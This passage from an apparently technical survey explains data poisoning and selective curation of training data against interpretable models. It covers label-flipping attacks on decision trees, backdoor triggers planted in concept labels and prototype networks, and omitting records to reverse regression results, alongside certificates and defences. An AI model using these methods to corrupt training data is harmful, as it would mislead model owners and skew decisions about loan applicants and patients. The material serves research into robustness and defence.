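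Now suppose someone relabels one repaid loan as a default among the high earners in postcode B, and two defaults as repaid among the low earners in postcode A. Income and postcode predict opposite outcomes for the 38 people in these two groups, so each of these flips gives income one fewer correct prediction and postcode one more. Income starts with 80 of the 100 outcomes right and postcode with 76. After two flips both have 78 right, and after the third postcode leads by 79 to 77. Three flips among the other 62 people would have affected both features equally and left income at the root.

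A one-question tree trained on the true labels lends to everybody with a high income. Trained on the altered labels, it lends to everybody in postcode A. Three false labels have reversed the decision for 38 of the 100 people. The owner would see almost nothing in the accuracy, since the new tree fits 79 of the labels in the file and the honest one fitted 80. (It fits only 76 of the true labels, but the owner no longer has those.)

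Changing the root question also changes the later ones. With income at the root, the high-income branch holds 31 people from postcode A and 19 from B, and the natural next question is postcode. With postcode at the root, the postcode-A branch holds 31 high earners and 19 low earners, and the next question is income. In this example the second question changes no decision in either tree, because both of its answers lead to the same majority class, so a penalty on the number of leaves would remove it. But any third question, such as one about savings, now has to split a different set of people in each branch.

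Decisions further down a tree rest on fewer records and are easier to change. If the tree trained on clean data had kept the split below its root, flipping one label would have made it refuse the 19 high earners in postcode B, because only 9 of them, less than a majority, would then be labelled as repayers. A larger dataset doesn't remove the near tie at the root. With 10,000 applicants in the same proportions, flipping 201 well-chosen labels (2% of the dataset) puts postcode at the root.

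### Estimating the damage of a flip

The attacks on linear models follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to a record would do the most harm. A tree that changes only in jumps has no useful gradient. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much a fitted model depends on one training record, fail on trees for the same reason.

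Trying every combination of flips is infeasible, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 records out of 1,000. A greedy search is more practical. It tries flipping each label one at a time, retrains the tree each time, keeps only the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats. Making 500 flips in 5,000 records this way still requires training up to 2.5 million trees.

In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) made this search faster with what they describe as the first white-box poisoning attack designed for trees. Their attacker can only flip labels and wants to make the model as inaccurate as possible. The method, Timber, exploits the fact that one flip rarely affects the top of a tree. The gain of a question depends only on how many records of each class fall on each side of it. Each question therefore has only four kinds of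 flip to consider (a positive or a negative record, on the left or on the right), and the training algorithm can work out the gain after each kind with little extra computation.

A record is stable at a given point in the tree if flipping its label would not change the split there. To estimate the damage of a flip, Timber follows the record down from the root to the first point where it is not stable, and retrains only the part of the tree below. In an illustration by Calzavara and colleagues, that part contains 400 of the 1,000 records. This gives exactly the same result as full retraining. On a data set of e-mails, the search took about three hours instead of seven. On the largest data set, it took 1 hour 41 minutes, while the ordinary greedy search had not finished after ten hours. On the smallest data set, the bookkeeping took more time than it saved.

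Searching one flip at a time can miss attacks that need several flips to take effect. In the loan example, the first two flips leave the one-question tree unchanged, so a search that looks only one step ahead cannot distinguish them from useless flips. The damage that Timber finds is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker with the same budget could do. Even a quicker version of Timber, which accepts the first flip that lowers accuracy, did more damage than the full version on one of the four data sets.

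These are the results for the full version with a budget of 10% of the training labels. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect model, combines the share of positive cases that the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| Data set | Clean training data | Poisoned | Poisoned, neighbours' labels restored | Poisoned, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
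| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (e-mail) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast (tumours) | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

One defence gives each record the label held by most of its nearest neighbours. The other, bagging, trains many models on small parts of the data and lets them vote. On Musk2, relabelling recovered a third of the loss in score and bagging less than a quarter, but on the tumour data bagging recovered all of it. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the tumour data, on which a tree with a single question already scores 0.95. They also tuned both defences for the best possible score, so an owner who does not know what to tune for might recover less.

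On Musk2, accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.88, while the F1 score more than halved. Accuracy obscures most of the damage because only 15% of the records are positive, so a model that never predicts the positive class would have an accuracy of 0.85.

These figures come from random forests of 7 to 15 trees, some up to 20 questions deep, rather than from single readable trees. A single tree could be easier to damage because no other trees can outvote it, but a short tree also has fewer places where a small group of records decides the outcome. The experiments do not show which effect matters more, and they do not test targeted attacks like the one on the loan tree. Calzavara and colleagues note that there has been little research on such attacks against groups of trees.

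Forests look much sturdier in other experiments. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped labels on images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels flipped, logistic regression lost 7 percentage points of accuracy, while a random forest lost at most 0.75 points at any of the three budgets. Forests probably did better here than against Timber because this study used the same generic attack on every model, whereas Timber picks each flip for the damage it does to the specific forest under attack. Forests seem to cope well with label errors unless the errors are chosen to harm them.

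### Proving that a prediction could not have changed

A failed attack does not show that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that can sometimes prove that no attack within a given budget could have changed the prediction for one case. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate.

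The manipulator may have added up to $n$ records to the training file. The owner cannot tell which records were added, so the clean file could be the received file with any set of up to $n$ records removed. A prediction is robust if the trees trained on all of these possible files would give the case the same label.

Drews and colleagues illustrate the idea with 13 records, each with one number and one colour. The best single split is whether the number is at most 10. Of the nine records with numbers of at most 10, seven are white and two are black, and the remaining four records are all black. The tree therefore classifies a new case with the number 5 as white. If up to two records may be false, there are 92 possible honest datasets, and one could train a tree on each. With 1,000 records and up to 10 false ones, there would be about $10^{23}$ datasets, too many for this approach.

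Antidote uses abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that runs a program once on a description of many inputs instead of on each input separately. Here the description consists of the received file and the number of records that may have to be removed. The training algorithm uses only counts, so Antidote replaces each count with a range. In the example, the same question remains the best whichever two records are removed. Among the nine records on its left side, the share of white ones could be as low as 5/7, if two white records are removed, or as high as 1, if both black ones are removed. White has the majority in every case, so Antidote proves the prediction robust without training any more trees.

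When possible clean training sets would lead to different splits, Antidote keeps every split that could have been best and follows the input down each one. It builds only the paths that this input could take, which is much simpler than describing all possible trees.

The main test used images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images and trees two questions deep. The later version of *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that Antidote proved 38 of 100 test images robust to 64 added records, at an average of about 800 seconds each. For one image, the proof covered 192 added records, 1.5% of the training set. A good share of predictions could withstand this much interference, even though trees have a reputation for instability, supported by earlier work that Drews and colleagues cite.

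A prediction that Antidote fails to prove robust may still be robust. The ranges that Antidote calculates are wider than the true ones, because it works out the top and the bottom of each fraction separately. In the example, it puts the lowest possible share of white at 5/9, when the true figure is 5/7. If four records were in doubt and the question stayed the same, white would still win by at least 3 to 2. But Antidote could not prove this, because its range for white would start at 3/9 and overlap with its range for black, which would reach 2/5. Antidote also stopped without a result when it ran out of memory or exceeded one hour, which happens more often with deeper trees and larger budgets. Each certificate covers only one prediction, so a lender would need a separate one for every applicant.

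### Proofs for a suspected kind of error

*Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extends Antidote beyond added records. The user can specify whether the suspected problem is missing records, wrong labels, fake records, or a mixture of these. The user can also confine the problem to a group, for example by assuming that up to 1% of the women in a personnel file wrongly got a negative evaluation. If records are missing, there can be infinitely many possible honest files, but the method still works because it only has to track counts.

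Unlike bagging, certifying an ordinary decision tree does not change the model. Meyer and colleagues chose this approach partly because defences with guarantees tend to replace a readable model with a large collection of models.

They tested trees with one or two levels of questions, which are certainly readable. These are the percentages of test cases with proven robustness when some of the training labels may be wrong:

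| Data set | Training records | Levels | 0.1% wrong | 0.4% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 1,262 | 1 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Census income | 32,561 | 2 | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,629 | 1 | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |

On COMPAS, doubt about 46 labels leaves 97% of the predictions without a proof of robustness, even though the tree has only one split. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the differences between datasets depend on how well the top split separates the outcomes. On a scale where 0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is none, the best split scored 0.30 on the census data, 0.35 on the drug data and 0.45 on COMPAS. When the outcomes in each group are almost evenly mixed, changing a few labels can change a group's majority or make a different split the best.

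Part of the shortfall can come from the method, though, and the loan example shows how much. Meyer and colleagues use Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$ for two classes, in place of entropy. Summed over the 100 applicants, it is 32.0 after the income question and 36.5 after the postcode question, where lower is better. If one label may be wrong, their formulas widen these scores to ranges of 28.1 to 36.1 and 32.6 to 40.6. Because the ranges overlap, the tool has to follow both questions, which lead to different predictions for 38 people. It can therefore prove robustness for only the other 62, although all 100 predictions are robust, since it takes three label flips to change which question the tree chooses. A low certification rate is thus a reason to look more closely at the model, but it doesn't show that the model is fragile.

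The most worrying result is that, with 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, Meyer and colleagues could certify the predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. The top question separated the outcomes less well for Black people (0.46) than for White women (0.41; lower is better). Random changes to the training data also reversed more predictions for Black people than for White people, so the gap is probably not just due to the loose ranges.

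The gap depends, however, on which labels one suspects are wrong. When Meyer and colleagues assumed that only negative labels of White people could be wrong, because the police might have overlooked some of their offences, the gap almost vanished, and Black men became the group with the most certified predictions. When they assumed instead that only positive labels of Black people could be wrong, about half of every group was certifiable at 0.4%, but the gap returned with larger amounts of error. A certificate therefore depends on an assumption about the errors, and nothing in the data shows which assumption is right. The certificate also does not show that the prediction is correct, because a tree's prediction can be wrong and still be robust to label errors.

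### Provably optimal trees and rule lists

Greedy training fixes a tree's top split before evaluating any of the splits below it. Newer algorithms search the whole family of trees and return one that provably minimises the share of misclassified records plus a penalty for each leaf. They rule out large groups of trees without building them, by proving that no tree in the group could be good enough to return.

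A greedy algorithm can choose a different root when one split's gain rises slightly, even if the two finished trees would be equally accurate. An exhaustive search compares finished trees, so a manipulator has to overcome the best tree's lead over the others. Changing one record alters any tree's number of errors by at most one, so it alters one tree's lead over another by at most two errors. Changing $K$ of $n$ records can therefore shrink the lead in error rate by at most $2K/n$.

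*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this result. The Rashomon set contains all models whose objective is within a given tolerance of the best. If two datasets of $n$ records differ in at most $K$ of them, every model in the Rashomon set of one is also in the Rashomon set of the other when the second set's tolerance is larger by $2K/n$.

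In the loan example, the income tree has an error of 0.20 and the postcode tree has an error of 0.24, with two leaves each. Two flips can close this gap of 0.04, and three can reverse it. The optimal tree therefore changes after the same number of flips as the greedy one, so exhaustive search offers no protection when the features are nearly tied.

Such ties between whole trees are common. Xin and colleagues developed the first algorithm to list the complete Rashomon set of sparse trees. On the COMPAS data, at one setting of the penalty, they found about $10^{12}$ trees within 15% of the best. They also removed 1% of the records from a survey on restaurant coupons, choosing people who often visited expensive restaurants in one test and people above a certain income in another. Trees that had been good on the full data mostly remained good, but the best tree sometimes changed.

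Hsu and colleagues found the same stability when they modified records in four data sets. After they changed 6% of the records and raised the tolerance accordingly, more than 80% of the near-optimal trees were still in the set. This offers only limited reassurance to a lender, who uses just one tree. If there are already many good trees, a manipulator only has to change which one ranks first, without making a bad tree look good.

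The theorem can help the owner, although Hsu and colleagues do not present it as a defence against poisoning. If at most $K$ records are false, the tree that honest data would have produced must be within $2K/n$ of the best tree on the received data. An owner who can list all the trees within that distance knows that this tree is among them. If they all give an applicant the same decision, no manipulation of up to $K$ records can have changed it. This amounts to a robustness certificate for optimal trees and avoids the loose ranges of Antidote, but the list can be far too long to store. When the trees disagree, the owner cannot tell from the data which one honest data would have produced.

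The same reasoning applies to rule lists if training minimises errors plus a penalty for each rule. However, a change near the top of a rule list can affect every rule that follows, whereas a change in one branch of a tree doesn't move the people in other branches. The three flips that reversed the leaf of 40 borrowers would make the first rule of the lender's list worse than no rule. Once training drops that rule, the 40 borrowers fall through to the next one, which approves anybody with a missed payment.

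It is unknown how much poisoning rule lists and optimal trees can withstand in practice. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that poisons the training data of either. Hsu and colleagues come closest, but their proof that short rule lists are fragile concerns evasion rather than poisoning.

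## Additive, concept-based and prototype models

A few false records can change a decision tree's decisions about people who have little in common with those records, because a new split at the root sorts everyone differently. In an additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, false records mostly affect people with similar feature values. Poisoning is also a concern for concept-based and prototype image classifiers, which make part of a neural network readable. Concept-based models report the concepts they detect in an image, and prototype models show similar training images.

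### Additive models

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient dies in hospital, a generalised additive model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of death, $b$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The left-hand side is called the log-odds. It is zero when death and survival are equally likely and negative when survival is more likely.

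Suppose a hospital's model uses age as its only feature, and its curve has a separate height for each age band. Training sets each height to the log-odds of death among patients in that band. For a band with 4 deaths among 20 patients, the height is log(4/16) = −1.39. A manipulator then adds ten false records of deaths to that band.

| Age band | Patients | Deaths | Log-odds | Log-odds after ten false deaths at 65–74 |
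|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40 | 2 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| 50–64 | 30 | 3 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| 65–74 | 20 | 4 | −1.39 | −0.13 |
| 75 and over | 20 | 8 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The predicted risk at 65–74 rises from 20% to 47%, and the other predictions stay the same because the records behind them are the same. (Software often centres each curve around zero, which slightly shifts the printed heights of the other bands, but the constant offsets this.) A logistic regression with a single weight for age would have moved its whole line, including the part for 30-year-olds. Ten false deaths would have the same effect in a file of 100,000 patients if this band still held only 20.

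The effect is less contained when the model has several features. Suppose it uses two, whether the patient is 65 or over and whether the patient has heart disease, and nobody under 65 in the training data has heart disease. All ten false deaths are of patients aged 65 or over without heart disease.

| | Patients | Deaths | Log-odds | After ten false deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, no heart disease | 40 | 2 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
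| 65 or over, no heart disease | 20 | 4 | −1.39 | −0.13 |
| 65 or over, heart disease | 20 | 8 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| **Contribution of being 65 or over** | | | **+1.56** | **+2.81** |
| **Contribution of heart disease** | | | **+0.98** | **−0.27** |

The model has three parameters and three groups to fit, so it fits them all exactly. The false deaths raise the contribution of age. To keep the prediction for the third group correct, training has to lower the contribution of heart disease by the same amount, and heart disease now appears to protect patients. (A real additive model for pneumonia, trained on genuine records, gave asthma a similar protective effect.) For a 40-year-old with heart disease, the predicted risk falls from 12% to 4%, although none of the false records described a patient that young or one with heart disease. This happens because age and heart disease overlap so much in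 the data. If they were unrelated, the false records would change the heart disease curve much less.

Many additive models use smooth curves instead of separate bands. Smoothing lets neighbouring records counteract the false ones, but it also spreads part of the damage to neighbouring bands. If a simple smoother left half of the 1.25 jump in its own band and moved a quarter to each side, the curve would rise by 0.63 at 65–74 and by 0.31 in each adjacent band.

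Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, calculated how much false data a single smooth curve can absorb. They studied the smoothing spline, which minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total squared curvature, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve. The manipulator changes a share $\rho$ of the $n$ outcomes to any values between $-M$ and $M$. Up to a constant factor, the average squared error of the fitted curve is then at most

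$$\lambda R \;+\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n\sqrt[4]{\lambda}} \;+\; \rho^2\,\frac{M^2+\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $R$ is the total squared curvature of the true curve and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the ordinary noise. The first term is the cost of flattening real bends in the curve, the second comes from the noise, and the third from the false outcomes. Making $\lambda$ sixteen times larger cuts the third term to a quarter but makes the first sixteen times larger. More false data therefore calls for more smoothing, and the owner pays for it in lost detail.

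With a suitable $\lambda$, the error goes to zero if the share of false records shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows, but Moradi and colleagues prove that no fitting method can guarantee this if the share stays constant. They assume that the manipulator cannot choose the feature values and that the records cover the whole range fairly evenly. The result therefore gives little assurance about sparse ranges, such as patients over 95, where a few false records can outnumber the true ones.

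As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of poisoning attacks designed for additive models. The closest experiments come from statistics. In the simulations in *A robust spline approach in partially linear additive models* (2021), some kinds of outliers distorted the curves fitted by least squares, while outliers had almost no effect on those fitted by a robust method. But those outliers were generated by fixed rules, and a manipulator could search for records that do more harm or attract less attention.

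### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. First, a neural network predicts a list of named concepts, such as "white wings" or "short beak". A second model then predicts the species from that list alone. A user can read the list, correct a mistake in it, and see whether the prediction changes. Training minimises the errors in both steps together:

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{c_j}\big(g(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

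Here $g$ predicts the concepts from image $x_i$, $f$ predicts the species from the concepts, $y_i$ is the true species, $c_{ij}$ records whether concept $j$ is present, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the concepts. The training data therefore need concept labels as well as species labels. A standard collection of 11,788 bird photographs has one species label and 116 concept labels per photograph, which makes almost 1.4 million concept labels in total. Many of these concept labels are subjective or wrong even when nobody has manipulated them.

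*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes CAT, an attack that uses concept labels to plant a backdoor. The trigger, which activates the backdoor, is a set of values for certain concepts. CAT writes these values into the concept labels of a small share of the records and changes the class label of those records to a target class, leaving the photographs unchanged. CAT uses concepts that have little to do with the target class, while an enhanced version, CAT+, picks concepts and values for their statistical association with it.

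The trigger involved 20 of the 116 concepts in the bird dataset and 17 of the 85 in a second dataset of 50 kinds of animal. The attack succeeds when the model assigns an image from another class to the target class once the trigger is present.

| Data | Poisoned records | Accuracy without trigger (CAT+) | Success of CAT | Success of CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (clean model: 80.7%) | 2% | 80.3% | 24.4% | 77.7% |
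| | 5% | 78.8% | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| | 10% | 75.5% | 59.3% | 93.0% |
| Animals (clean model: 84.7%) | 2% | 82.9% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| | 5% | 80.6% | 50.0% | 45.4% |
| | 10% | 77.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

With 2% of the bird records poisoned, CAT+ lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point and still succeeded more than three quarters of the time. On the animal records, it did no better than the basic version. Success also depends heavily on the target class. All these figures are for one class, which Lai and colleagues list among the most vulnerable bird species, and the attack had little effect when some other species were the target.

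The success rates also depend on a step that a real attacker could not normally take. In the tests, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the list of concepts that the first model passes to the second. An attacker using the finished system can supply only an image, and that image would have to make the first model output the whole trigger. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and describe finding such images as a new problem. Their figures measure how thoroughly the second model learned the false rule, and the success rate of a complete attack could be much lower.

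Checking the concept labels by eye seems unlikely to reveal poisoned records. Three computer vision experts looked at the concepts of 30 poisoned and 30 clean records and tried to pick out the poisoned ones. Their F1 scores were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Marking all 60 records as poisoned would also have scored 0.67.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) later proposed a defence called ConceptGuard in *Guarding the Gate*. It sorts the concepts into groups with similar descriptions, trains a separate classifier on each group, and takes a vote among their predictions. A classifier trained only on colour concepts can learn only the colour part of the trigger. With 5% of the records poisoned, using four groups reduced the success rate of CAT+ on the bird dataset from 89.7% to 17.2%, and using six groups reduced it on the animal dataset from 63.8% to 9.2%. Accuracy on clean bird images was practically the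 same as without the defence.

However, the results vary erratically with the number of groups. On the animal data set, CAT+ succeeded 5.4% of the time with four groups but 67.5% of the time with five, a higher rate than with no defence. With ten groups, both attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time on both data sets. More groups seem safer overall, but an owner who does not know the trigger cannot test which number works.

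ConceptGuard also comes with a robustness certificate. Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger of $t$ concepts can change at most $t$ votes, and each changed vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. Ignoring ties, the prediction is safe if

$$t \le \frac{N_1 - N_2}{2}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. Even if the vote is unanimous, this covers a trigger of at most two concepts with four groups and three concepts with six. The tests used 20 and 17. The large reductions in the experiments are therefore encouraging, but the certificate does not explain or guarantee them. It also treats a group without trigger concepts as unaffected, although the attack changes class labels too, and every classifier learns from those.

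### Prototype networks

A prototype network justifies its prediction by likeness to stored training examples. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because its head resembles the head in a particular training photograph. In ProtoPNet, an influential network of this type, an encoder first turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The prototypes are lists of the same kind, and the similarity between a patch and a prototype is

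$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, so $s$ is high when $d$ is close to zero. The last layer combines these similarities into a score for each species. Near the end of training, the algorithm replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from the training images of its species, which gives the user a real picture to look at.

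Prototype models are vulnerable because $d$ measures distance between lists of numbers produced by a learned encoder. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species and kept every label correct. The compression left faint traces that people hardly notice. The trained network found strong similarities between prototypes and compressed test images of these species, but the similarities dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions. The network had learned to use the compression traces as evidence of the species, yet its explanations showed only matching parts of birds. This can also happen without a manipulator, for example when two hospitals store their scans in different formats.

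In a separate experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added faint noise to test images without changing the training data. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, but still classified the species correctly. Cleaner training data would not necessarily remove this weakness to altered inputs.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) attacked the stored examples. They trained ProtoViT, a newer prototype network, to recognise birds, replaced its prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars, and trained it a little further. The best version now compared birds with headlights and car doors, yet its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. With prototypes from bird species outside the training data, its accuracy was almost the same, at 85.6%.

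This is a striking result about explanations but weaker evidence about data poisoning, because the encoder had already learned from genuine photographs to tell the birds apart, and Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the finished model. When their only change was to substitute car images at the step that chooses the prototypes, which is closer to what a data curator could do, the accuracy of the three versions was between 69% and 77%, low enough that an owner would probably notice.

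Their other experiment planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype network, trained on medical images. They added copies of the training images with a small patch in one corner and the opposite diagnosis. They also changed the training objective so that an image's explanation would look similar with and without the patch. For one version trained on skin lesions, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 87.5%, and the patch changed 91% of diagnoses. Baniecki and Biecek note that in a simpler backdoor, without the changed objective, a prototype could highlight the patch and reveal the attack. A data supplier who cannot change the training code would therefore find it harder to hide the backdoor.

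| Experiment | Change to the training data | Other change to training | Change to the later input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed images | Compression for half of the species | None | Compression removed |
| Head on stomach | None | None | Faint noise |
| Car prototypes | Car images as the source of prototypes | Further training of a finished model | None |
| Hidden patch | Copies with a patch and the opposite diagnosis | Objective that hides the patch | Patch in a corner |

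Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for secure uses because an attacker can't replace a named concept with an image, such as a picture of a car. They wrote that no one had studied backdoors in these models, but CAT, a backdoor attack on them, had appeared five months earlier.

In all these models, the parts that a person reads are learned from data. On a points card, "income below 20,000" has a fixed meaning, and manipulated data can change only the number of points assigned to it. Likewise, in an additive model, the data determine the shape of the curve for age but not what age means. In a concept bottleneck model, however, the meaning of "white wings" depends on what the network learned from the people who labelled the wings, and in a prototype network the data shape both the examples and the measure of similarity. A reader can therefore follow the reasoning of either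 of these models perfectly and still be wrong about what its words or pictures refer to.

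## Choosing which true records to include

Strategic data shaping by selection means choosing the records, the period they cover, the features or the outcome label to influence the resulting model. An inspector who compared each record with the original paperwork would find no errors.

A curator who leaves out records faces the same two-level problem as a poisoner, except that $\mathcal{B}(D)$ contains only subsets of the true data. The curator therefore needs true records that disagree with each other, while a poisoner can place a false record anywhere in the permitted range.

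### Leaving out one record

In the earlier regression example, five records lay on a line with a slope of 1, and a false sixth record at (4, −6) changed the slope to −0.43. If the original file instead contains all six records and the curator deletes the sixth, the slope changes from −0.43 to 1. The deletion repairs the data if the sixth record was a typing error, but if it was a real case, the deletion suppresses the only evidence that $y$ falls when $x$ is high. The same five records remain either way, so no analysis of them alone can distinguish the two cases.

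Leaving out true records can also change a tree's decisions. In the leaf with 22 defaults and 18 repaid loans, relabelling three defaults as repaid reversed the decision. Reversing it by omission means leaving out five defaults, because relabelling a default also adds one to the repaid count. However, omission puts no false records in the file for anyone to find.

Curators also leave out records for good reasons, so a missing record is not evidence of manipulation. A useful test is whether the curator would have made the same choice if it had moved the model in the opposite direction. In 2009, for example, Angelucci and De Giorgi reported that when the Mexican programme Progresa gave cash to poor households, other households in the same villages also consumed more. They had removed households with consumption above 10,000 from this second group, which is standard practice because a few extreme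 values can distort a regression. But a curator who tried several limits and kept the one with the most convenient result could end up with the same file.

The choice of dates raises the same difficulty. The Progresa data cover three periods, and the estimated effect on the households that received no cash was −5.4 in the first, 22.9 in the second and 21.5 in the third. Angelucci and De Giorgi did not rely on the first period because the programme was still starting up, which would have been an equally good reason if the first estimate had been the highest. A lender that starts its file just after a recession may have a good reason, such as a change in its loans, or it may prefer a points card based on good years.

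A proxy label is harder to classify. Suppose a lender wants to predict repayment but uses "missed no payment in the first year" as the label, after seeing that this produces the model it prefers. Each label is true of the first year. It seems reasonable to call this selection if the lender describes the label accurately, and falsification if it names the column "repaid".

### Finding the records that decide a coefficient

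The fewer records a curator has to leave out to change a conclusion, the more easily they could have chosen that conclusion. Trying every possible set of omissions is impractical. There are more than a billion ways to leave out four records from 400, so at one second per regression the search would take over 33 years. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) proposes an approximation that takes a fraction of a second for a simple regression on thousands of records.

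Their method gives each record a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the record is in the data and 0 if it is not. The influence $\psi_i$ of a record is the rate at which the coefficient changes as its weight changes. For least squares, the influences on all the coefficients are

$$(X'X)^{-1} x_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the record's residual. This is the one-record formula without its denominator. The method then treats influences as if they simply add up, so that leaving out a set of records $S$ changes a coefficient $b$ to roughly

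$$b - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i$$

To turn a positive coefficient negative, the analyst sorts the records by influence, starts with the largest, and adds up influences until the total exceeds the coefficient. For a negative coefficient, the analyst starts with the most negative influence. The analyst then reruns the regression without the chosen records. If the sign changes, this confirms that removing those records is enough to reverse it, however rough the approximation was.

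These are the influences on the slope in the six-record example, where the slope is −0.43:

| Record left out | Influence | Predicted slope | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | 0.24 | −0.67 | −0.89 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.05 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| (0, 0) | −0.02 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| (1, 1) | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.47 |
| (2, 2) | 0.20 | −0.63 | −0.70 |
| (4, −6) | −0.51 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The method correctly picks out (4, −6) but predicts a slope of only 0.08 without it. The exact change in slope is the record's influence divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is its leverage in the full file, here 0.64. In a file of thousands, most records have a leverage close to zero, so the predicted and exact changes nearly agree. The approximation gets worse as the set of removed records grows. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene activity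 data and likewise predicts that it will be most accurate for small sets.

### How few records decided published results

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to several well-known economic studies. The most extreme result came from a trial of microcredit (small loans for people with little access to banks) in Mexico. Among about 16,500 households, those with better access to loans earned 4.55 dollars less in business profit every two weeks, adjusted for local prices. Leaving out one household changed this to a gain of 0.40 dollars.

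The original estimate had a standard error of 5.88, so chance alone could easily have produced a loss of that size, and a change of sign means little by itself. But leaving out 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, gave a gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55. That gain is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large an estimate if there were no effect. A curator could have reported a clear benefit by leaving out those 15 households.

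Precise results can be fragile too. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A study of the lottery found that people with the insurance were 9.9 percentage points more likely to say that their health was not poor. This estimate was more than five standard errors from zero, yet leaving out 155 people (0.66%) turned it slightly negative. The study also estimated the effect on the number of days on which poor health did not limit usual activities, and leaving out ten people (0.05%) changed whether that effect was statistically significant.

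In the Progresa study, the effect on the poor households that received the cash was much more robust than the effect on the households that did not. Reversing its sign in the last period required removing 697 records, or 6.6%. For the households that did not receive the cash, removing three records changed whether the effect was significant, even though Angelucci and De Giorgi had already trimmed the extreme values from this group. Trimming does not reliably prevent this sensitivity, because the records that support a conclusion need not be outliers.

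Nor does a larger sample solve the problem. Broderick and colleagues show that, under their approximation, leaving out a share $\alpha$ of the records can reverse a coefficient's sign if

$$\frac{|b|}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error multiplied by the square root of the number of records. $T_\alpha$ depends mainly on $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 1%, it is about 0.027 if the influences follow a normal distribution, and never more than 0.1. With 10,000 records, leaving out 1% can then cancel an effect of 2.7 standard errors. With a million records, the standard error is a tenth as large, so leaving out 1% can cancel an effect of about 27 standard errors.

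The method can fail badly outside simple regressions. In a more complex model of all seven microcredit trials, Broderick and colleagues used it to choose 0.5% of the records to leave out, aiming to reduce the estimated variation between countries, but the estimate rose. Rerunning the model without those records exposed the mistake. If the method finds no decisive set, there is no set to check this way, and a small one may still exist.

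### Proving that no small set exists

Finding the smallest decisive set exactly is computationally hard. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) prove that the worst-case running time must grow roughly like $n^d$, where $n$ is the number of records and $d$ the number of coefficients. With 1,000 records and ten coefficients, $n^d$ is $10^{30}$. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

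The problem is manageable for two or three coefficients. Moitra and Rohatgi allow an analyst to leave out fractions of a record. Once the other coefficients are fixed, finding the smallest decisive set is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Trying many values for the other coefficients gives an upper bound on its size. Dividing the possible values into regions and bounding the size within each region gives a lower bound.

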